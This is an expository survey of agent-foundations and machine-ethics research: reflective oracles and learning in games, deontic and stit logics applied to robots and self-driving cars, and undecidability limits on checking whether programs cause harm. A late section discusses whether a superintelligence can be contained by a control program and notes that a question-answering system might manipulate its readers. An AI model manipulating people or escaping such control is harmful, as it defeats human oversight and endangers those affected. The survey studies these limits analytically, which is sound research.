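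Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents like these always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The agents don't need a list of the players, since each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment.

Being able to predict an equally powerful agent doesn't settle which decision theory to use. These agents are causal, so they defect against their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are each divided by 3 and action 1 is defecting, E outputs 1 with probability 2/3.

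### Between computable and halting

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues showed that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities but never indicates when they have settled. Their program lists all the questions and searches for tables of answers.

1. At stage k, a table gives the probability of a yes for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
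2. The program runs the machines in those questions for k steps and rejects any table that these runs contradict.
3. It extends a surviving table to stage k + 1. If no extension survives, it goes back and tries another table.

A reflective oracle exists, and the program never rules out the tables of its rounded answers, so at least one table remains at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program changes its choice at that stage only finitely often. Its final choices converge to a reflective oracle.

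So no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If one could, then with the limit-computable oracle it could work out when the guesses for that oracle had settled. A program could then calculate the probability of each answer the oracle might give to a question about that program, instead of asking the oracle that question. It could always produce the output to which the oracle gives the lower probability, and the oracle would be wrong about it.

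Reflective oracles are still stronger than any computer. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 on some inputs and runs forever on others. If we ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 on a given input, the answer is correct whenever the program halts, and we get some answer even when it doesn't. By recording the first answer to each question, we can extend every such program to a function that has an output for every input. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* defines a PA oracle as one that can do this, and notes that PA oracles are equivalent in power to complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. The recorded answers are therefore enough to compute such an extension, which no program can list.

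In the other direction, Leike and colleagues search for an infinite path through a tree with finitely many branches at each point. A standard result in computability theory is that a PA oracle can find such a path, so it can calculate the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle. Every oracle for the halting problem is a PA oracle, but some PA oracles can't solve the halting problem.

### Players who know the game

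Suppose all players have access to the same reflective oracle. The class of strategies that programs can compute with this oracle contains all computable strategies. It also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class, since an agent can find them by using the oracle to compare actions.

The beliefs must be computable with the oracle too. A player's belief about an opponent is a weighted mixture of all the strategies in the class. To predict the next move, the player has to divide by the probability that the mixture gave to the moves so far. The program for the mixture gets this probability by querying the oracle about the program itself.

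*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, did not state or prove that solution fully correctly. In an infinitely repeated computable game, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε > 0. Players of matching pennies who care almost only about the current round learn to choose heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer randomising.

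This seems to conflict with John Nachbar's earlier impossibility results, but the oracle's class of strategies lacks a property that those results assume. Nachbar showed that, in many games, players can't learn to predict each other if their class of strategies has certain natural properties. One is that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, and always gives the counterpart's moves at least some fixed positive probability. The oracle's class contains a strategy with no such counterpart. In round t, it queries the oracle about the t-th program on the list and does the opposite. Each deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and in the corresponding round it makes a move to which this strategy gives probability zero.

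Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued differently that if we add a small random amount to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly the same expected value. Rational players then don't randomise, and in matching pennies they can't both predict each other and respond rationally. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real payoffs. They add that some programs in the players' beliefs never halt, and the oracle can set those programs' probabilities to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is valid, but it means convergence can depend on very fine adjustments by an oracle that all the players share.

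### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins the other, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither tries to, because each started out nearly certain that it would never get any reward again if it departed from its own pattern.

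Thompson sampling overcomes such beliefs by adding exploration. A player picks an environment at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. It then updates its probabilities and picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work for every computable game with any number of players. For every ε greater than 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The players don't have to know the rules, or even that other players exist. The proof builds on results that Leike and colleagues had announced, with details in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

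The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. It also doesn't show that the players would respond well in situations that never arise, since they can't learn about parts of the game they never see. It compares each player only with the best strategy from its current position, so a player that has destroyed all its future prospects by exploring counts as optimal, because no strategy could do better from there.

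### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, plans only its current action and predicts its later ones, whereas an ordinary planner works out what it will do at every later step. Their results assume that the agent's real strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers possible for itself, but they gave no example of a class that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. They note that gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI.

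*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, so its action can be evidence about everything else. Reflective oracles ensure that the real universe is among the agent's hypotheses even if that universe contains other agents of the same kind.

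The agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, which favours universes whose agents resemble each other. For example, suppose describing one agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes slightly more than 1,000. Other things being equal, the universe with the copies is more probable by a factor of nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

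Such an agent reasons evidentially, so it cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does approximately as well as possible according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. This result extends evidential reasoning about twins to agents that can't read each other's code.

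But these agents inherit the problems of evidential decision theory. They would presumably pay the researcher who demands money over a possible scandal. The equilibrium is also weaker than it may sound because experience may not correct an agent's wrong beliefs about actions it never takes, as with logical inductors.

### Learning a rule for part of a sequence

A simpler approach is to let AIXI predict its own actions with ordinary Solomonoff induction, without the new oracle. Wyeth and Hutter studied this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment that shows the agent its last action, so every even bit of the history repeats the bit before it. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn even this rule if an adversary chooses the odd bits. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic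 rules. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would itself choose actions that cause this failure.

Kusum proves that a version of Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle always learns the rule. Its class of hypotheses includes the predictor itself and any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

1. Construct a rival hypothesis that is certain of the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits.
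2. The rival is in the class, so the predictor gives every finite sequence at least some fixed fraction c of the probability that the rival gives it.
3. On a sequence that follows the rule, the two agree about the odd bits, so those factors cancel. The product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits therefore never falls below c.
4. These probabilities must approach 1, since otherwise their product would approach 0.

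The fraction c depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule. If c is 2⁻²⁰, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. The odd bits can be arbitrary, so the result also covers a classifier that must learn a computable rule for labels while an adversary chooses the examples.

The result extends to rules that give only a probability for the next bit, or only upper and lower limits on that probability. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the rescaled ordinary predictor can learn rules that give probabilities, and Kusum's theorem leaves that question open.

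The reflective predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. For example, we can collect the occasions when its probability for a 1 lies between 0.6 and 0.7, giving less weight to those near the ends of the range. If their total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s converges to that range. Logical inductors have a similar property, but in general their guarantee of convergence needs a condition on how soon they receive the outcomes, whereas Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it predicts the next.

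Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class. The predictor stores this information in its forecasts for special histories. At most one of these histories occurs along any sequence, so the predictor loses little accuracy. It is an open question whether the original predictor also has this property.

### Which oracle to use, and how to limit it

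A game with several equilibria has several suitable reflective oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of these, so game theory's old problem of equilibrium selection remains.

The players also have to share an oracle. If separate designers choose different oracles, an agent's opponent may again fall outside its class of hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for independent players, but think it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A shared oracle is easiest to justify for one agent that predicts itself.

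A reflective oracle can assign any probability to a program that never halts, so every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit-computable. Every computable distribution is computable with every reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any other distributions are. They also ask how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

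Real agents most need a version of this theory with limits on time and memory. The search for a limit-computable oracle is far too slow to be practical, since even ten questions give about 10³⁰ tables to consider. Wyeth and Hutter regard unbounded computation as reflective AIXI's main limitation. An agent that can already compute everything its oracle allows has no use for a faster successor, so it is unclear, as they note, how it would treat improvements to itself.

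Fallenstein and colleagues provide a possible starting point. They consider a finite set of questions about programs, where each program always halts, calls the oracle only on questions in the set, and makes at most B calls. They turn n such questions into a game with n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of the game answers all the questions correctly. With three questions and at most two calls, the game has 15 players. Finding a small reflective oracle thus becomes a problem in algorithmic game theory, which studies how hard equilibria are to compute. But the method doesn't account for the time the agents spend finding the equilibrium, which a bounded theory would have to include in the game.

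## Logics of obligation and choice

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict others as powerful as itself, but someone still has to give the agent a utility function. Researchers in the branch of machine ethics that uses explicit moral rules start from duties instead. They write these as formulas and use deontic logic to derive what the duties require in a particular case. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace deontic logic as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Deontic logic began as a special case of modal logic, so it shares roots with provability logic.

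### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds a symbol O to propositional logic. Op means that p ought to be the case, O¬p that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p that p is permitted. The axioms and rules are those of GL, with O in place of □ and the axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, in place of Löb's axiom. As in GL, O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq, while D rules out conflicting duties.

D can't be a law of provability, because it would state that PA never proves both a sentence and its negation, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Neither the logic of obligation nor the logic of provability includes the principle that □A implies A. The logic of obligation omits it because people break their duties.

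In Kripke models for this logic, each world is linked to one or more ideal worlds, and Op is true at a world if p holds in all the ideal worlds linked to it. It follows that every logical truth is obligatory, although according to *Deontic Logic* it is difficult to find a sense in which it should be. It also follows, as Alf Ross noticed, that a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. A machine that satisfied each derived duty in the easiest way might burn the letter.

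### A duty that arises from breaking another

Roderick Chisholm described a more serious problem in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* presents a version with four statements about a promise to help a friend on Friday: (1) you ought to keep the promise; (2) it ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise on Saturday; (3) if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise; and (4) you don't keep it. The statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let k stand for "you keep the promise" and a for "you apologise".

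1. Ok
2. O(k → ¬a)
3. ¬k → Oa
4. ¬k
5. O¬a, from lines 1 and 2.
6. Oa, from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict axiom D, so a machine with these four premises could derive any duty. Without D, the machine could still derive that you ought both to apologise and not to apologise, and from this that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. It could also derive O(k ∧ a), a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

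Rewriting the premises causes other problems. If line 2 becomes k → O¬a, the new line follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. Spurious proofs rely on the same fact. If line 3 becomes O(¬k → a), the new line follows from line 1, and so does "it ought to be that if you break the promise, you burn down your friend's house". The machine also can't infer from the new line 3 that it should now apologise, which is the conclusion it needs.

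Many logicians therefore use a separate operator for conditional duties, O(a/¬k), that is not defined using O and the ordinary "if". José Carmo and Andrew Jones combine it with two kinds of unconditional duty. In their system, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both.

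### Seeing to it that

Standard deontic logic describes what ought to be the case, but not who should bring it about. The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, adds agents and their choices. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define its models as follows.

- Moments form a tree that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, and each history has a numerical value.
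- At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories through that moment into groups. Choosing restricts the future to one group but doesn't determine which of its histories will occur.
- Histories that separate only at a later moment belong to the same choice now.
- Every choice of one agent is compatible with every choice of another.

An agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every history its choice allows.

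John Horty used this framework in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) to define what an agent ought to do. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. Nature can count as one of the other agents. When there are finitely many choices, an agent ought to see to it that φ if every undominated choice guarantees φ.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge, a tunnel or a coast road. The bridge takes 20 minutes in any traffic. The tunnel takes 10 minutes in light traffic and 30 in heavy, and the coast road takes 30 in light traffic and 40 in heavy. The bridge and the tunnel both dominate the coast road, but neither dominates the other. Both of these undominated routes take at most 30 minutes, so the robot ought to arrive within 30 minutes, but it has no duty to take the bridge in particular.

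This definition brings decision theory and its disputes into deontic logic. If the forecast in Newcomb's problem counts as nature's choice, taking both boxes dominates, so Horty's agent ought to take both, as in causal decision theory. A game between two copies of a deterministic program doesn't fit the framework, because the last condition requires a history for every combination of moves and the copies can't make different moves.

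### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Dominance also gives too little guidance when an agent lacks information. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss an example from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and there are enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, but blocking the other shaft kills them all. If both stay open, each fills halfway and one miner drowns. The last column of the table gives the average number saved if the two locations are equally likely.

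| | Saved if in A | Saved if in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Clearly we ought to block neither shaft. But on Horty's definition we have no duty to leave both open, because no option dominates another. An ordinary argument also seems to prove that we ought to block a shaft.

1. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
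2. If they are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
3. If they are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
4. Therefore, either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

The argument takes each location in turn, uses modus ponens (from "if p, then q" and p, infer q), and combines the results. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the modus ponens step fails. The rules for "or" are not to blame, because a similar problem arises without them. We ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that we ought to block shaft A. By line 2, it would follow that the miners are not in shaft A, but nobody can work out where the miners are just by thinking about duties.

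On Kolodny and MacFarlane's account, an "ought" statement is true or false relative to a body of information, and "if" temporarily adds its antecedent to that information. "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" is true, since blocking shaft A would be best if we knew the miners were there. But "we ought to block shaft A" is false relative to what we actually know, even if the miners are in fact in shaft A. Modus ponens fails because an antecedent can be true without being part of our information.

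A natural alternative is to apply "ought" to the whole conditional, so that line 2 becomes O(in A → block A). Line 4 then no longer follows. But if every ideal world might, for all we know, be the actual one, then in each ideal world the miners are in one of the shafts and we block it. Standard deontic logic then implies that we ought to block one shaft, which is just as bad. The separate operator for conditional duties avoids this. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that it treats "if … ought" as an idiom, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all known languages had the same idiom. This is a good objection to a theory of English, but it matters less to someone designing a formal language for a machine.

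In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens. Philosophers are still proposing other solutions, such as the one in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026). Whichever solution is right, a program that reasons about duties must distinguish supposing that the miners are in shaft A from learning that they are.

Comparing expected values gives the right answer without considering each location separately. If the probability that the miners are in shaft A is p, blocking A saves 10p miners on average and blocking B saves 10(1 − p). Blocking neither is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

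The calculation requires numerical values, not just a ranking of outcomes. If leaving both shafts open saved only four miners, the outcomes would still have the same order, but at even odds it would be better to block either shaft, which saves five on average. Kolodny and MacFarlane similarly argue that whether one should speed through a blind intersection depends on whether the unlikely hazard is a collision or a mud puddle.

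What someone "ought" to do can also depend on what an adviser knows. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about the flow of water. The adviser can see that blocking shaft A would kill one miner wherever the miners are, while either of the other options could kill all ten. The adviser will say, "You ought to block shaft A." This isn't the best choice given all the facts or given what the rescuers know, so distinguishing an objective "ought" from a subjective one isn't enough to explain the advice.

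### Duties from expected value

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds expected value into a logic of action. In Deontic Action Model Logic, each possible world has a number measuring how desirable it is. An action leads to a set of worlds that the agent can't tell apart, and the action's expected deontic value is the average of their values. Under the assumption that φ, an agent ought to take an action if φ holds afterwards and no available action has a higher expected value. In the miners puzzle, blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has an expected value of 9, so the agent ought to block neither.

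The logic can also derive a duty to share information. Suppose one drug works almost every time unless the patient has an allergy, in which case it never works. Another drug works 40% of the time either way. Alice must choose the drug, and only Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. Given what Alice knows, the first drug has an expected value of about 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first, which will fail. If she knew about the allergy, she ought to give the second. Cignarale uses this to derive that Bethany ought to tell Alice about the allergy.

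Cignarale offers a proof that the logic is sound and complete, meaning that its axioms yield exactly the formulas true in all its models. The proof rewrites every formula about obligation as one without the obligation operator, in a logic already known to be complete. But at least one of the rewriting axioms needs correcting. Under the printed axiom for negation, an agent ought to do α under the assumption ¬φ exactly when α is possible and the agent has no obligation to do α under the assumption φ. If φ is ⊥, which is false after every action, this makes every possible action obligatory, including blocking shaft A. Adding the condition that α has the highest expected value repairs this axiom.

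The logic also treats all worlds as equally likely. It can't represent rescuers who are 95% sure that the miners are in shaft A, and so would save an average of 9.5 miners by blocking it. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work.

### Norms with weights

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) starts from norms instead of the value of outcomes. "Doxastic" means "about belief", and a norm in this logic can depend on what an agent believes. The logic allows duties only about simple statements, not combinations with "and" or "or", so Ross's inference can't arise. Something can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

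The designer lists conditional norms and gives each a weight. When a norm's condition is true, its duty takes effect, and the agent picks the decision with the lowest total weight of broken norms. This handles Chisholm's problem, because an agent that has broken a promise has broken one norm if it apologises and two if it doesn't, so apologising is better whatever the weights.

In the main example, a self-driving car should move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). An emergency vehicle is approaching.

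| | Cost with no cyclist | Cost with a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

When it is uncertain whether a cyclist is there, Engesser and Ciabattoni judge each of the car's actions by its worst case. Moving right could incur a penalty of 2 and staying incurs a penalty of 1, so the car stays. They reject averaging because the possible situations may not be equally likely. But the worst-case rule ignores probabilities even when they are available. With a 1% chance of a cyclist, moving right would have an expected penalty of only 0.02, and the car would still stay.

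When no cyclist is there, the car's choice differs from the best choice given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two agree under certain conditions, which include that the agent's beliefs are true and that the norms are "local". Norms are local when their conditions concern the agent's own beliefs and the agent has settled beliefs about the norms themselves. The car's norms then become "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and have ruled out a cyclist" and "don't move right if you haven't ruled out a cyclist". A car that is unsure breaks no norm by staying, even if the lane is empty. The two choices agree because the new norms no longer require the car to yield in that situation, so the ambulance is no better off.

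For local norms, Engesser and Ciabattoni also prove that finding the best decision reduces in polynomial time to weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem, provided that every decision open to the agent is consistent with the facts. In weighted partial MaxSAT, some clauses must be true and others have weights, and a solver minimises the total weight of the false weighted clauses. Each norm gets a variable that is true exactly when the agent breaks it, and a weighted clause stating that the variable is false. MaxSAT is NP-hard, so some cases may still take very long to solve. They have yet to implement the method.

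### Norms for an agent that learns

Makarova and Abbas apply a deontic constraint to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy that maximises its total reward. They use a version of Horty's account in which the best choice is the one with the highest expected value. The reward represents only the agent's mission. A home-care robot might earn more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, while separate norms require that breakfast usually follow the shower and that medication follow breakfast. Makarova and Abbas think it would be hard to design a single reward that correctly balances speed with these norms.

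Makarova and Abbas use norms that set probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. At each state, it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough and switches to one if that increases the reward. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that obeys the norm and cannot be improved by any permitted change at a single state. A policy that differs at several states may still be better.

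As printed, the algorithm measures the probability of compliance from the state where the agent takes the action, which isn't quite enough. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.5. It has a 0.5 chance of getting to a junction, from which a safe route always leads to the goal. A more rewarding route from the junction succeeds half the time. The more rewarding route passes the test at the junction, but taking it reduces the robot's overall chance of success to 0.25. Measuring compliance from the starting state would fix the problem.

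Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small examples. In the first, which had four states, it found the best policy that satisfies the norm. In the second, a six-state grid with a hazard, it stopped at a policy that was only locally best. When they added random exploration, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

### A test for maxims

The systems described so far take their norms or values as given. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to derive norms from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could also will as a universal law. A maxim combines an action with a purpose, since the same cut with a knife may be murder or surgery depending on its purpose. A maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from assuming that the agent wills both the maxim and a world in which everyone with that purpose acts the same way.

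Olson gives formal proofs that it is impermissible to make a false promise to get travel money, to murder a rival for a job, or to never help others so as to have more leisure. The proof about promising goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone else also wants travel money, so in the imagined world somebody makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
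3. A promise gets money only if someone believes it, so the agent's false promise doesn't get money.
4. But in willing the maxim, the agent wills that the false promise does get money.

The assumption in line 2 is too strong, because it implies that the agent's own false promise is enough to make everyone stop believing promises. The contradiction then follows even if nobody else copies the agent, so the proof doesn't depend on Kant's universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional violations and that expressing this would require quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

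Olson does not prove that the logic is sound or complete. To establish that a maxim is permissible, a machine would have to show that no contradiction follows from it, and a search for one may never end. The result also depends on how someone describes the action. Murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass the test. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

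### Where the values come from

One objection to all these systems is that their moral content comes from outside the logic. Cignarale's logic needs a number for every world, and Engesser and Ciabattoni's needs a weight for every norm. If the norm about emergency vehicles had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the car would move right despite the possible cyclist. Olson's logic needs fewer moral axioms, but it relies on background facts and descriptions that can decide the verdict.

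Makarova and Abbas encounter the problem in another form, because duties in stit logic are supposed to follow from the values of histories. If no reward for individual steps captures a norm, a designer needs another way to decide which histories are best, and that requires a logical formula like the norm itself. Makarova and Abbas therefore take the formula as given and do not construct the values behind it.

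Defenders of this approach can reply that the logic makes conflicts explicit, so people can check them. When a cyclist is present, Engesser and Ciabattoni's system contains both "moving right is obligatory" and "moving right is forbidden", and a designer can see which norms are responsible and how much each one counts. The same compromise would be much harder to find in a single learned reward. Writing everything out also helps readers find mistakes, such as the faulty axiom for negation.

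But the logic can reveal conflicts only between norms that someone has written down. If the designers had forgotten to write a norm about cyclists, the car would move right with a penalty of zero, and nothing in the calculation would show the mistake.

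## What no general procedure can decide about a machine's conduct

Even if designers wrote down every norm they cared about, someone would still have to check that a program follows them. But computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems programs can solve, shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever break even a very simple rule.

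### The halting problem and harm

A question about programs is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable.

1. Write a program D that takes the code of any program B and uses H to find out whether B halts when its input is its own code.
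2. If H answers yes, D loops forever. If H answers no, D halts.
3. Run D on its own code. If D halts, H answered no and was wrong. If D loops forever, H answered yes and was wrong.

So H can't exist.

If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting shows that a program will never halt. Call a property confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every program that has it and never outputs yes for any other, though it may run forever on the others. Halting is confirmable, but never halting is not. If both were, alternating between steps of the two confirming procedures until one output yes would decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

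No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever does harm. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program B halts on an input y. We would write a new program that first runs B on y, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when B halts on y, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, while a program Q has it. A program that first runs B on y in isolation and then acts like Q has the property exactly when B halts on y. If the inactive program has the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written,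 such as whether it has fewer than 100 instructions, which a checker can easily decide.

### A robot guard and a suspect engineer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned this result into a moral dilemma. They began with cases in which a runaway trolley endangers people on a track, and the agent either has no good option or lacks the information to recognise one. In their last case, the agent has a good option and the information needed to recognise it.

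An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. On some date, or after some sequence of signals, the software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot must keep the engineer in custody if the software would ever do this, and release the engineer otherwise. The source code determines which option is clearly right, and the robot has no time limit, but no algorithm makes the right choice in every such case.

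Englert and colleagues prove that it doesn't help if the engineer promises that the software always finishes quickly, even though this rules out infinite loops. The proof starts with an arbitrary program B and input y.

1. Write switch software that takes an input of n symbols and simulates the first n steps of B on y.
2. If B halts within those steps, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it sets the switch safely.
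3. With an efficient simulation, the software always finishes in time proportional to n.
4. Some input makes it endanger the workers exactly when B halts on y.

A robot that could judge all such software could therefore solve the halting problem. Testing the software on a finite number of inputs isn't enough either, because B might take more steps to halt than the longest test input has symbols.

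The proof shows that each robot fails in at least one case, though different robots may fail in different cases. No single piece of software makes every robot fail, because for any particular software, either a robot that always releases the engineer or one that always detains the engineer makes the right choice. The dilemma also depends on tying the engineer's freedom to the verdict on the software. A robot could instead release the engineer and refuse to install anything it can't verify. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it.

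### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting-to-harm reduction to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if a control program stops it from acting exactly when acting would harm humans. They assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. It could then run the program from the reduction, so no control program is right in every case.

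The paper's title overstates this result. A control program could prevent all the harm by blocking everything, or by blocking only what it couldn't prove harmless, which would still allow some useful actions. Neither program meets the paper's definition of containment, because both block some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the error rate must stay above zero even in the best case, but every error could be a refusal of a harmless action.

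They also argue that considering only classes of programs that are easier to verify would not help, because a superintelligence would need a language that can express every program. But a system that can run any program can still be proved safe. For example, an interpreter could run whatever program it receives but skip every instruction to perform the harmful operation, and it is easy to prove that this interpreter never performs the operation. In practice, however, harm to humans is not a single instruction that a designer can remove. A system that only answers questions might still manipulate the people who read its answers.

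Others have drawn stronger conclusions. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that computers can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. This is false as a general claim, since it is easy to predict what a program will do if it prints one word and stops. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The interpreter is as expressive as a program can be, and some of its behaviour is undecidable, but the property that matters for safety can be proved.

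### What a finite record can settle

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asked which rules a gatekeeper can apply to programs before they run if it must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Every program with a given property has such evidence exactly when the property is confirmable. The table shows the answers for four rules.

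| Rule | Can evidence confirm every program that obeys it? | Can evidence confirm every program that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the auditor when the input is 0 | Yes | No |
| Never open the safe | No | Yes |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of its run up to that point proves that it did, but no finite record can prove that a program never will. Two constructions show that neither obedience to the rule about requests nor violation of it can be confirmed.

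- One program answers request n if B has not halted on y within n steps, and otherwise loops forever. It answers every request exactly when B never halts on y.
- Another program waits for B to halt on y before answering anything. It breaks the rule exactly when B never halts on y.

A procedure that could confirm either fact for every B and y could also confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible. Leaks of a secret are hard to confirm for a similar reason. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if it receives one secret, but waits for B to halt before publishing a 0 if it receives the other. An observer who sees an empty report can't tell whether it will stay empty.

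By the Rice-Shapiro theorem, a property of the functions that programs compute is confirmable exactly when some program can list finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a function has the property if and only if it matches every entry in at least one table. For example, "outputs 7 on some input" is confirmable because a program can list every one-entry table whose output is 7. "Never outputs 7" is not confirmable, because any finite table without a 7 also matches functions that output 7 on some other input.

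Pérez-Acle proves a similar theorem for all of a program's observable behavior, using finite records of events instead of the tables. A property may then be impossible to confirm because later events could undo it, as with never opening the safe, or because no finite record is enough, as with answering every request. Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules that require a visible act, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program obeyed such a rule, but the program can still open the safe afterwards.

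### Programs that a checker can certify

A property can be undecidable over all programs and still be provable for particular ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but the halting problem would still be undecidable. Similarly, a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, and opens the safe if it finds one, is safe because PA is consistent. PA can't prove that the program is safe, but PA+1 can.

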